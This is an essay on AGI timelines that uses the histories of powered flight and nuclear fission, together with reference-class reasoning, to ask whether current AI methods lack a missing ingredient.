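# Flight, fission, fusion and protein structure prediction as guides to a missing ingredient for AGI

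## What the historical comparisons are meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive, partly because they disagree about what stands in the way. Some expect present methods to produce AGI as companies add computing power and data. Others think there is a missing ingredient, an undiscovered idea or method without which more computing power and data would not be enough.

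Nobody can use a list of remaining steps to predict when someone will have a new idea, so people on both sides argue from history. They compare the search for AGI with powered flight, nuclear fission (splitting atomic nuclei), controlled fusion (joining nuclei to produce power) and protein structure prediction (working out a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks).

Definitions of AGI differ, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on which one is used. GovAI's *New Survey*, which reports an expert poll on safety practices, uses the term for systems that match or exceed human performance across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks, which is an easier standard to meet than virtually all of them. There is therefore no agreed test for whether AGI has been reached. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance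 of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. When asked about automating occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

### Who thinks something is missing

Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably the best-known holder of the view. Early in 2025 he told the news agency AFP that making large language models (LLMs) bigger would not by itself produce human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*). LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text. LeCun still held this position in September 2026, when he said in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy,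 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*).

LeCun instead wants a world model, an internal representation of the environment that lets a system predict what its actions will do. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reported that LeCun told a Seoul conference that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws, and that his company, AMI Labs, is developing world models with a design named Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. So he thinks he knows roughly what the missing ingredient is and has a candidate for it.

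Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a milder version. He told Big Technology that known techniques still have plenty of headroom, and later in the interview said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He suggested continual learning (a system that goes on learning after its training ends), better memory, and longer or more efficient context windows (the stretch of material a model can take into account at once). He would like a system to have these abilities, but naming them is not the same as having methods to produce them.

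Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the problem is how current systems store what they learn. He said in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that all current approaches train large "feedforward circuits", which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. LeCun, Hassabis and Russell agree that something may well be missing, but each gives a different account of what it is.

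### The survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figure on this subject comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that collected answers from 475 people for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

That is a large majority, though a share of people is a different thing from a 76% probability.

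Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research; about a fifth were students. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. If so, a mostly academic sample will lean towards doubt. Respondents also chose which themes to answer, with slightly over 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body). The 76% figure therefore may not describe all 475 respondents, although Live Science presented it that way.

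The survey is also old for this field. The same Live Science article describes GPT-5 as a rumoured model that had never appeared, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

People can also doubt that scaling will suffice without believing that an undiscovered idea is needed. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Symbolic AI dates from the 1950s, so someone could call scaling "unlikely" to succeed and expect the remaining work to be combining two existing approaches. AAAI lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both.

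### Four morals that conflict

People cite flight to show that a goal can be close while eminent people still call it remote or impossible. They cite fission to show that experts can dismiss an idea only a few years before someone builds a working device. Fusion is the standard warning that a goal can stay decades away however often its supporters announce a date. Protein structure prediction is cited to show that the right method can quickly solve a problem that has gone unsolved for half a century.

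What these comparisons suggest about AGI depends largely on which one is chosen. Someone thinking of flight will dismiss the 76% as the sort of expert pessimism that the Wright brothers proved wrong. Someone thinking of fusion will instead distrust the expert optimists whom Barfield quotes, such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The age of the problem doesn't settle the matter either. AI researchers have been at work since the 1950s, which suggests more waiting if AGI is like fusion but is little guide to the future if it is like protein structure prediction.

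### Reference classes and their problem

Forecasters distinguish between two ways of estimating how long something will take, the inside view and the outside view, which were popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Forecasters taking the inside view reason from the details of the project, such as which abilities AI systems lack, who is working on them, and what those people might try next. Forecasters taking the outside view set most of those details aside and look at how similar projects turned out. To do this, they need a reference class, which is a set of past cases judged similar enough to the new one to forecast it, and a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened within that class.

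A forecast based on a single famous case takes an outside view with a reference class of one. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* gives "ambitious STEM technology" and "notable mathematical conjectures" as examples of larger classes, and notes that forecasters may then adjust the resulting forecast for inputs such as the number of researchers and the money spent on computation.

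Historical rates are hard to apply to a single event because it belongs to many classes, and the classes have different rates. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that someone finds AGI's missing ingredient within ten years. The search belongs both to the class of problems that attract heavy investment and to the class of problems that are more than fifty years old.

| Class | Past cases | Solved within ten years | Base rate | Median wait |
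|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with heavy investment | 20 | 8 | 40% | about 14 years |
| Problems open for over fifty years | 50 | 5 | 10% | about 66 years |

The median waits assume the same chance of success every year. A 40% chance over ten years then means about 5% a year, since 1 − 0.95^10 is roughly 0.4, and a 10% chance means about 1% a year. Both rows describe the past correctly, but their median waits differ by half a century.

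One remedy is to use only the cases that belong to both classes, which are more like AGI but fewer in number. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended something close to this, which was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Suppose that only two past cases had heavy investment and were over fifty years old. The table doesn't show whether researchers solved neither, one or both, so the success rate could be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if we knew the rate, two cases would be a poor guide.

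Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this difficulty affect accounts on which probability measures evidence, physical tendency or personal confidence, as well as those that define it as a frequency. He separated the metaphysical problem of what an event's real probability is from the epistemological problem of which probability should guide us. His answer to the metaphysical problem is that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, there is a chance of success given heavy investment and a chance given fifty years of failure, but no unconditional chance of success. The epistemological problem remains, because a forecaster still has to choose which condition to reason from.

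More data would be of limited help in predicting the arrival of AGI, because that is a single event. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions made at once, but cannot solve it for an individual one.

Historical comparisons are also distorted by a selection effect, because writers choose cases and quotations for how they turned out. If 100 experts each called some invention remote and 95 were right, writers would quote the five who were wrong, and someone who read only those quotations would conclude that experts who call things remote are always wrong. The four cases here are famous partly because of how they ended or, for fusion, because the expected success still hasn't come.

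### Three questions inside one date

It helps to ask separately whether AGI requires a missing ingredient, when someone will find it, and how long it will then take to build AGI. People who argue from history usually predict a date for AGI without separating these questions.

The answers can come apart. The ITU report cites a forecast, given to TIME magazine, that AGI could be five to ten years away with a few big breakthroughs beyond today's language models. That forecast combines a missing ingredient with a short wait. Someone else could think that nothing is missing and still expect decades of building chips and power stations. In symbols, with M for "an ingredient is missing" and T for "AGI arrives within ten years":

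P(T) = P(not M) × P(T given not M) + P(M) × P(T given M)

Suppose someone puts P(M) at 75% and thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if nothing is missing. Suppose also that building AGI takes no time once the ingredient is found. With the 10% base rate from the table, the total probability of AGI within ten years is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 22.5%. With the 40% base rate, it is 45%. The choice of reference class doubles the answer even though P(M) stays the same. Whether anything is missing has to be judged from evidence about AI, not from the history of aircraft or reactors.

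The cases also bear on different stages of the wait, finding the idea and building the technology. Physicists understood the fusion reaction long before anyone tried to build a power plant around it, so most of the delay belongs to building. Citing fusion to argue that AGI's missing idea will take decades to find confuses these two stages. The four years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first reactor in 1942 were also building time.

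### Five questions for every case

To make the histories comparable, the sections that follow put the same questions to each.

1. What was missing? It may have been an idea, but it may equally have been an engine, a material, a body of data or money. If no idea was missing, the case cannot show how long ideas take to find.

2. Did people know that it was missing? A field that can name its gap can aim at it, and outsiders can watch the gap close. Where nobody suspected the gap, forecasts made beforehand tell us little, whether they were gloomy or cheerful.

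3. Was there an existence proof, something already in the world that shows a goal is physically possible, as birds did for flight? The human brain plays that part for AGI. An existence proof answers people who say "impossible" and gives no date: people had watched birds for thousands of years before 1903.

4. Which enabling conditions had to be met? An enabling condition is something other than the key idea that had to be in place first, such as a light engine or a large dataset. These conditions matter for base rates, because years of failure before they were in place say little about the chance of success afterwards.

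5. What did experts say at the time? Here it matters who was speaking, about exactly what, and whether colleagues disagreed. A wrong forecast from a celebrated outsider is weaker evidence about expert judgement than a wrong forecast from someone doing the work, and the quotation books seldom mark the difference.

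## Powered flight and the Wright brothers

On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made four flights in a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. Two years earlier Wilbur had told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and ten weeks earlier the *New York Times* had predicted a wait of at least a million years. Those two forecasts are the main reason flight comes up in arguments about AGI.

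### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used Wilbur's remark in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was answering people who thought AGI safety work could wait until AGI was clearly close.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. As Yudkowsky tells it, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. They could all see the smoke, but nobody wanted to be the one who panicked. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects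 that the signs of AGI, like the smoke, will always be open to argument.

He claims that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to build them. He cites Wilbur's estimate of fifty years and a similar misjudgement about nuclear fission by the physicist Enrico Fermi. He argues that someone who says "fifty years" usually means that they don't see how to do it, and they would feel the same if the solution were two years away. Most experts are even worse placed to predict a breakthrough, because its date depends on what the best-informed people know. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have now, although whoever solves the problem may have better ones.

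Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely predict with confidence when a technology will arrive if it is more than a year or two away, that the next breakthrough will leave everyone unsure how many more remain, and that safety research should start without waiting for a sign that AGI is near. He does not conclude that AGI is near, and he grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

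He supports this with a story about a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He argued that if they could rule out so little over two years, they had no good grounds for ruling out AGI over ten. This step is weaker than it looks, because an engineer in 1850 might have had no idea how steam engines would improve by 1852 and still have been right to rule out a trip to the moon by 1860.

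A forecast like Wilbur's may not be a mistake. Suppose that a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year. The average wait is then fifty years, and it is still fifty years after three decades of failure, just as someone rolling a die for a six is no closer after ten bad rolls. A forecaster who knew the odds exactly would say "fifty years" every year until the technology arrived. The chance of success within any two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so about one such forecast in 25 would be as far off as Wilbur's. We can't tell from a single case whether the forecaster judged the odds badly or judged them well and was surprised.

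This model assumes that nobody can see progress coming, which is rarely quite true. If a technology usually shows signs before it arrives, an observer who looks for them and finds none has some evidence that it is not close, though perhaps not much. The record of the Wrights' work is detailed enough to check what Wilbur could see when he made his forecast.

### What Wilbur said in 1901

Wilbur made the remark in August 1901, on the way home from a discouraging season at Kill Devil Hills, near Kitty Hawk. The brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated, and it sometimes tilted the wrong way when they tried to level it. He said it privately to his brother, and every version quoted today is a later recollection.

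The "fifty years" version is Wilbur's own. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates it to 1908. He was famous by then and was joking at his own expense in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France. In the fuller wording on the quotation site Quotewise, he says the flights demonstrated his "impotence as a prophet" and that he has avoided predictions ever since.

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces another account by Wilbur, in which he says he predicted men would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Wilbur was 34 at the time and Orville had just turned 30. The two versions agree fairly well, since fifty years would have taken them to 1951, three years after Orville died.

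The thousand-year figure comes from Orville, who remembered his brother saying "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" Mississippi State University treats the number as an exaggeration that grew in the retelling, but Time printed it as a direct quotation. Yudkowsky wrote "fifty" in 2017, but he and Nate Soares give "a thousand" in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

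The fifty-year version is the better evidence, since Wilbur gave it himself and much sooner. It means one of the two best-informed people in the world was wrong about his own project by a factor of about twenty. But he was tired and disappointed, and the mood didn't last. *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, from Today in Science History, includes a May 1900 letter to Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with many flight experimenters, in which Wilbur had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". On 18 September 1901, about a month after leaving camp, he told an audience of engineers in Chicago that the best available figures for air pressure on wings seemed to contain serious errors.

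Checking those figures led the brothers to a working glider, which they flew in the autumn of 1902. They then began building a powered machine and applied for a patent in March 1903. They therefore had about a year's warning of their own success, which fits Yudkowsky's one or two years.

### The *New York Times* and its million years

The other famous forecast came from an editorial writer who was not involved in the work. The *Times* published "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" on 9 October 1903, two days after a machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. According to Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take*, the writer mocked the pilot's cork jacket and called the trial a "ridiculous fiasco".

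The numbers come from a joke about evolution. The writer supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make a good flier out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. The writer then multiplied both figures by a thousand to get the time mathematicians and mechanics would need, "from one million to ten million years". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the passage in a note, but their main text makes the sarcasm sound like a considered estimate by saying that the newspaper "confidently asserted" the million-year figure.

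The writer attached one serious condition to the forecast, that engineers would have to overcome the relation between weight and strength in their materials. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* had raised the same problem in the nineteenth century, concluding that man would not fly until someone discovered a material combining the greatest strength with the least weight. This was a better kind of forecast than an estimate in years, because it named a condition for flight that readers could watch for. It was still wrong, since the Wrights built their machine from wood, cotton cloth and wire.

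Other journalists took Langley's side. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a notice of one of his failed trials, described the hostile newspaper comment as more regrettable than the accident and praised his years of work. Collections of bad predictions leave out such articles because they contain nothing that seems funny in hindsight.

### What the brothers had to solve

The basic layout of an aeroplane was about a century old by 1903. George Cayley, an English engineer, had proposed fixed wings for lift and a separate device for propulsion. This left the Wrights with four narrower problems to solve.

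The Wrights began with control. An aircraft can tip its nose up or down (pitch), tilt to one side (roll) or swing its nose left or right (yaw). Earlier glider pilots had mostly kept their balance by shifting their bodies. The Wrights' glider of 1900 had a movable surface at the front for pitch and wires that twisted the wings in opposite directions for roll. The twist made one wing meet the air at a steeper angle, which should have given that wing more lift and made it rise.

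On the Wright brothers' 1901 glider, the wing that met the air at a steeper angle sometimes sank when it should have risen. The steeper angle added lift, but it also added drag, which slowed the wing and could reduce its lift by more than the angle had added. The brothers had missed this when they flew the glider as a kite, because the ropes kept both wings moving through the air at the same speed. In 1902 they added a vertical tail, then turned it into a movable rudder linked to the wing controls. This gave the pilot control of pitch, roll and yaw.

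Their next problem was bad data. Engineers calculated lift with a formula:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, and C depends on the shape and angle of the wing. k is Smeaton's coefficient, a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, but the right value is about 0.0033, so they overestimated lift by about half. Since lift rises with the square of the speed, a glider needed about 1.23 times as much wind as they expected (the square root of 0.005/0.0033). The brothers had calculated that their 1900 glider would carry a pilot in a wind of 17 to 21 miles per hour. Correcting the coefficient alone raises that range to 21 to 26 miles per hour.

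Orville built a small wind tunnel from a starch box about eighteen inches long and used it for a day. The brothers then built a larger one, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes, and tested dozens of miniature wings to see which gave the most lift for the least drag. They used the results to design the 1902 glider, which had longer and narrower wings, and flew it more than 700 times.

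The Wrights next designed their propellers, treating each one as a wing travelling in a circle so that they could use their wind-tunnel data to predict its thrust. The propellers turned roughly 75% of the engine's power into useful work, so a 12-horsepower engine gave about 9 useful horsepower. With propellers of 50% efficiency, they would have needed an 18-horsepower engine to get the same.

The engine was the least original part of the Wrights' airplane. The brothers calculated that they needed about 8 horsepower, could not find a manufacturer to supply a light enough engine, and had their mechanic Charlie Taylor build one. It first ran in February 1903 and produced about 12 horsepower.

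In August 1901 the brothers lacked accurate data, a cure for the tilting problem, good propellers and an engine. It is hard to pick out a single missing idea among these. They already suspected that their data were wrong, and had thought of trying a vertical fin to stop the tilting. Wilbur could name much of what was missing, but his forecast was off by decades because he misjudged how long it would take to find. People who can say what AGI lacks may make the same mistake.

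### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), by contrast, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that the decade in which powered flight arrived depended on engines, and that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who would fly first.

On this account, the measure that matters is an engine's power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo hired a research assistant to collect figures for historical engines and plotted them against the ratio for bird muscle. Engines improved over time and matched bird muscle at about the time people first flew. He had guessed this before he saw the data.

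The data are rough. The assistant could not find the power or weight of many engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the overall picture, even if bird muscles in general turned out to be twice or half as powerful for their weight as this figure suggests.

He applies the argument to AI by imagining two parallel debates. In the modern one, an optimist says that the main things that matter are the size of a neural network and how long it trains. Once researchers can train a network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AI should follow within a few years. A sceptic objects that brains do many things that artificial networks don't, and that nobody understands how. In the other debate, set in the late 1800s, the optimist talks about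 engines, and the sceptic replies that birds flap, soar for long distances without flapping, perhaps sense tiny eddies in the air, and repair themselves. Nobody knew how to build a machine that did all this, but aeroplanes turned out not to need most of it.

Kokotajlo argues that evolution produces complicated and efficient organs whether or not a simpler design would do the job. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, so evolution favours elaborate ways of getting more out of a small one. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so animals do better if they are born with some of the right behaviour. Human brains would look complex and mysterious even if engineers could match them with a simple network ten times the size, so their apparent complexity is almost no evidence about whether a simpler design would work.

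This does not refute every argument for a missing ingredient. Kokotajlo accepts that someone can point to an ability that brains have and AI lacks, but asks them to show both that advanced AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

Kokotajlo gives the example of learning from little data. One could argue that an AI running a company or leading an army has to learn quickly, because the world changes before a slow learner has gathered enough experience. One could add that larger networks need less data, but would still need more than humans after several tenfold increases in size. Kokotajlo thinks this argument has the right form, although he suspects that some of its claims are false. He notes that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight had to wait for bird-like energy efficiency or for a solution to the control problem.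 Aeroplanes flew without that efficiency, and the control problem proved easier than it looked.

LeCun's world models and Hassabis's continual learning face the same two tests. Showing that current systems lack them is only a start.

Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence about AI. He would like someone to study other attempts to build things that nature already produced, since flight may not be typical.

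### Langley's better engine

Langley's machine, which he called the Aerodrome, is a good test of this argument because it had a much better engine than the Wrights'. His assistant Charles Manly had developed the engine from an earlier design by Stephen Balzer. On the figures usually given, the two compare like this:

| | Wright engine | Langley's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 12 horsepower | about 52 horsepower |
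| Weight | about 180 pounds | about 207 pounds, with cooling water |
| Power per pound | 12 ÷ 180 = 0.067 | 52 ÷ 207 = 0.25 |

Langley's engine was about 3.8 times as powerful for its weight as the Wrights' engine. Published weights differ according to whether they include water and accessories, but the gap is large whichever weights are used. Langley also had $50,000 from the US Army, while the Wrights spent roughly $1,000 of their own money.

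The Aerodrome failed twice, on 7 October and 8 December 1903, falling into the Potomac just after launch with Manly aboard. Kokotajlo reports that the Wrights' engine was close to bird muscle in power for its weight. Langley's engine had nearly four times as much power for its weight, so a good enough engine was clearly not sufficient for flight.

The cause of Langley's failure is less clear. His side blamed the launching gear, others blamed a weak frame, and the machine never stayed up long enough to reveal what else was wrong. It would probably have been in trouble anyway, because Manly had no effective way to control roll and no experience of gliding.

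Success with small models had misled Langley, whose unmanned steam-driven Aerodrome No. 5 flew more than half a mile in 1896. As boys, the Wrights had built larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the copies flew worse. In an account reproduced by the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, they explained that a machine twice as long in every direction needs eight times the power. Langley's engine supplied the extra power for a larger machine, but the frame was not stiff enough and the pilot had not learned to balance it.

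Kokotajlo replies that stronger engines make it easier to find a design that works, because cruder designs become good enough. He never claimed that a powerful engine would make a bad design fly, and he says himself that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have worked with an engine a hundred times more powerful. But with a hundred times the power for the same weight, someone could have attached rotors to a simple frame and flown without the Wrights' insights. Langley's design was not good enough even for his engine, but other people would have tried other designs.

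Events in France give some support to this. Alberto Santos-Dumont turned from airships to aeroplanes in January 1906, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *Winter and Spring*, and by that November he had flown 220 metres with an engine of about 50 horsepower. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre. These machines were powerful but hard to control. Historic Wings (2016) describes how French pilots kept their wings level and skidded through turns because they thought banking would make them crash, until they saw a Wright machine bank safely.

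However, the French were not working independently of the Wrights. Chanute had described the brothers' gliding to the Aéro-Club de France in April 1903, a visit covered in the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *The French Connection*. According to Dayton History Books Online, French belief in a successful flying machine had been at its lowest before that talk. So we can't use French progress to determine when people would have flown without the Wrights. Some time in the 1910s seems a reasonable guess, given how quickly engines were improving.

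The Wrights denied that powered flight had to wait for light engines. In an account of their later flights, they claimed that a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms (66 pounds) per horsepower at the speed of a bird, and that motors designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough. They were trying to sell their invention at the time, so they had reason to stress their own knowledge.

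A rough calculation suggests that they exaggerated. Without its engine, the 1903 machine and its pilot weighed about 570 pounds, or 47 pounds per horsepower. If the limit for the total weight was 66 pounds per horsepower, the engine could weigh up to 19 pounds per horsepower, and theirs weighed 15. They could have managed with an engine about a quarter heavier, but not with one twice as heavy.

This supports Kokotajlo's argument, because engines had only recently become light enough even for a very good design. But it also suggests that insight affected the date. Better wings and propellers allow a heavier engine, so someone who had the Wrights' data ten years earlier might have flown somewhat sooner, while someone with a worse design would have had to wait for lighter engines. By analogy, more computing power may reduce the number of new ideas that AGI needs, but Langley's failure is a reason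 not to assume that it reduces the number to zero.

### Why flight was a favourable case

The goal of powered flight was fairly clear. A person had to take off under power in a heavier-than-air machine, stay up and steer. People still argue about who was first, and Brazilian schools teach that it was Santos-Dumont, but few people who saw an aeroplane circle a field would deny that it was flying.

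Few people saw the Wrights' early flights. By October 1905 the brothers could stay up for half an hour, but they then stopped flying until 1908 (*How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, American Heritage). When news of the 1905 flights reached the Aéro-Club in January 1906, the glider pilot Ferdinand Ferber believed it, but his colleague Ernest Archdeacon refused to. *Scientific American* did not declare that there could be "no further doubt" until May 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, argued that journalists missed the story because they could not believe men had flown. Disagreement about AGI could last longer, because a public demonstration won't settle it if people define AGI differently.

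The brothers could also run trials cheaply and quickly. They tested miniature wings on a bench and full-sized gliders on sand dunes, where a bad landing usually meant only repairs. Each glide lasted seconds, and they could see at once whether a change had helped. AI researchers can also run small experiments quickly, but training a leading model takes months and costs a great deal, and they can't be sure beforehand that a method that works in a small model will work in a large one. Langley had the same difficulty scaling up from models to a machine that carried a man.

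Finally, the Wrights knew from birds that flight was possible. In a 1909 deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur said that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility", and that he and Orville came to believe in it because so many different kinds of animal could fly. They learned much less from birds about how to fly. Orville said years later that learning to fly from birds was like learning magic from a magician, because you notice what matters only after you know the trick (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine).

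Engineers learned from birds that a curved surface moving through air produces lift. They could leave out the flapping because a propeller provided the thrust, and they could measure lift and thrust separately. Artificial neural networks already copy the human brain loosely, but researchers do not yet agree on which parts of the brain AGI needs to copy, like the curve of the wing, and which it can leave out, like the flapping.

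## Nuclear fission and the chain reaction

The Wright brothers could see from birds that flight was possible. Physicists who wondered in the early 1930s whether anyone could draw power from atomic nuclei had no such example. They did know that the energy was there. As Kragh (2012) recounts in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated in 1903 that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories a year, and they supposed that all atoms held a similar store of "atomic energy". But radium releases its energy slowly, and nobody knew how to hurry it. (A uranium deposit in Gabon had run as a natural reactor nearly two billion years earlier, but nobody discovered this until 1972.)

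People who cite fission in arguments about AGI usually begin with September 1933, when Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard almost immediately thought of a way to produce it. Nine years later a team led by Enrico Fermi built a working reactor, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

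Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of atomic power as moonshine in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933, but his exact words are uncertain. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces two early reports. *The Times* reported that he said people who looked for power in "the transformation of the atoms" were talking moonshine, while *Nature* used the phrase "the merest moonshine". A cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), Herbert Anderson's memoir of the first reactor, gives a version that refers to releasing atomic energy "on an industrial scale".

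Of these, only the *Times* report includes Rutherford's reasoning, which was about protons. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had fired accelerated protons at lithium. A lithium nucleus that absorbs a proton splits into two helium nuclei and releases about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), over thirty times the proton's initial energy of about half an MeV.

But protons very rarely hit a nucleus. Both are positively charged, so they repel each other, and nearly every proton loses its energy to the target's electrons without reaching a nucleus. If one proton in a hundred million causes a reaction, which is roughly the right scale, an experimenter puts in 50 million MeV to get 17 MeV back, or about one part in three million. The blog post compares this to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine.

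Rutherford was right about protons, but he may have wrongly extended his verdict to every way of transforming atoms. Priceonomics blames him for overlooking the neutron, an uncharged particle that his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the *Times* report briefly mentioned using neutrons to transform atoms.

The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, argues that Rutherford knew nuclear energy might be within reach, especially through neutrons, and deliberately played it down because he dreaded a new war and a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, later recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on nuclear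 research.

The evidence for a deliberate policy is inconclusive. Rutherford had already expressed doubt about taming the atom in *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from the 1920s, before the discovery of the neutron, so his later doubts may have been sincere. His public statements would look much the same whether he was sincere or hiding what he believed. But if Jenkin is right, his famously wrong forecast was partly an attempt to mislead, which makes it weak evidence of how well experts predict.

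### Szilard's idea and the missing element

Szilard was a refugee from Nazi Germany living in London. He had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel in which scientists learn in 1933 how to speed up the release of atomic energy. Anderson notes that Wells, writing in 1913, got the date of the corresponding discovery, artificial radioactivity, almost exactly right.

The newspaper report irritated Szilard. As he crossed Southampton Row, he realised that an element which released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would split a nucleus, the two neutrons released would split two more nuclei, and those would release four neutrons. The American Nuclear Society dates the idea to 12 September, but the story of Szilard at the traffic lights comes from his own later recollections. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the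 idea to a wider exchange between disciplines, which makes it seem less sudden.

Neutrons solve Rutherford's problem in two ways. Nuclei don't repel them, so a neutron can wander through a block of material until a nucleus absorbs it. Making neutrons takes a lot of energy, but in a chain reaction each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so the experimenter only has to start the process.

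Szilard did not know whether any element behaved like this. His first candidate was beryllium, which physicists wrongly thought was unstable in the way he needed. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He then studied other elements, including indium, without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it drop the patent.

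Uranium nuclei had been splitting in Fermi's laboratory in Rome since 1934. Fermi and his colleagues fired neutrons at one element after another, and uranium gave them several new radioactive products. They compared one of these with the elements just before uranium in the periodic table, found no match, and suggested that they had made element 93. They did not check much lighter elements, because every nuclear reaction known at the time changed a nucleus only slightly.

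The German chemist Ida Noddack objected within months that the Rome group should have compared the product with every known element. She suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, which was right, but physicists ignored her. She had offered no experiment or calculation, and her disputed claim to have discovered element 43 had damaged her reputation. The group then missed more direct evidence of fission because the aluminium foil they used to block a uranium sample's natural radiation also stopped the fragments.

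AGI's missing ingredient may also be in an ignored paper. But we remember Noddack's story, like the famous bad forecasts, because of what was discovered later, and we tend to forget the ignored papers that were wrong.

Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin spent the next four years studying the supposed new elements. On 22 December 1938, the day after Szilard's letter, Hahn and Strassmann submitted a paper reporting that one of the products was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Fermi had received a Nobel Prize on 10 December, partly for the supposed new elements, which he had not in fact made.

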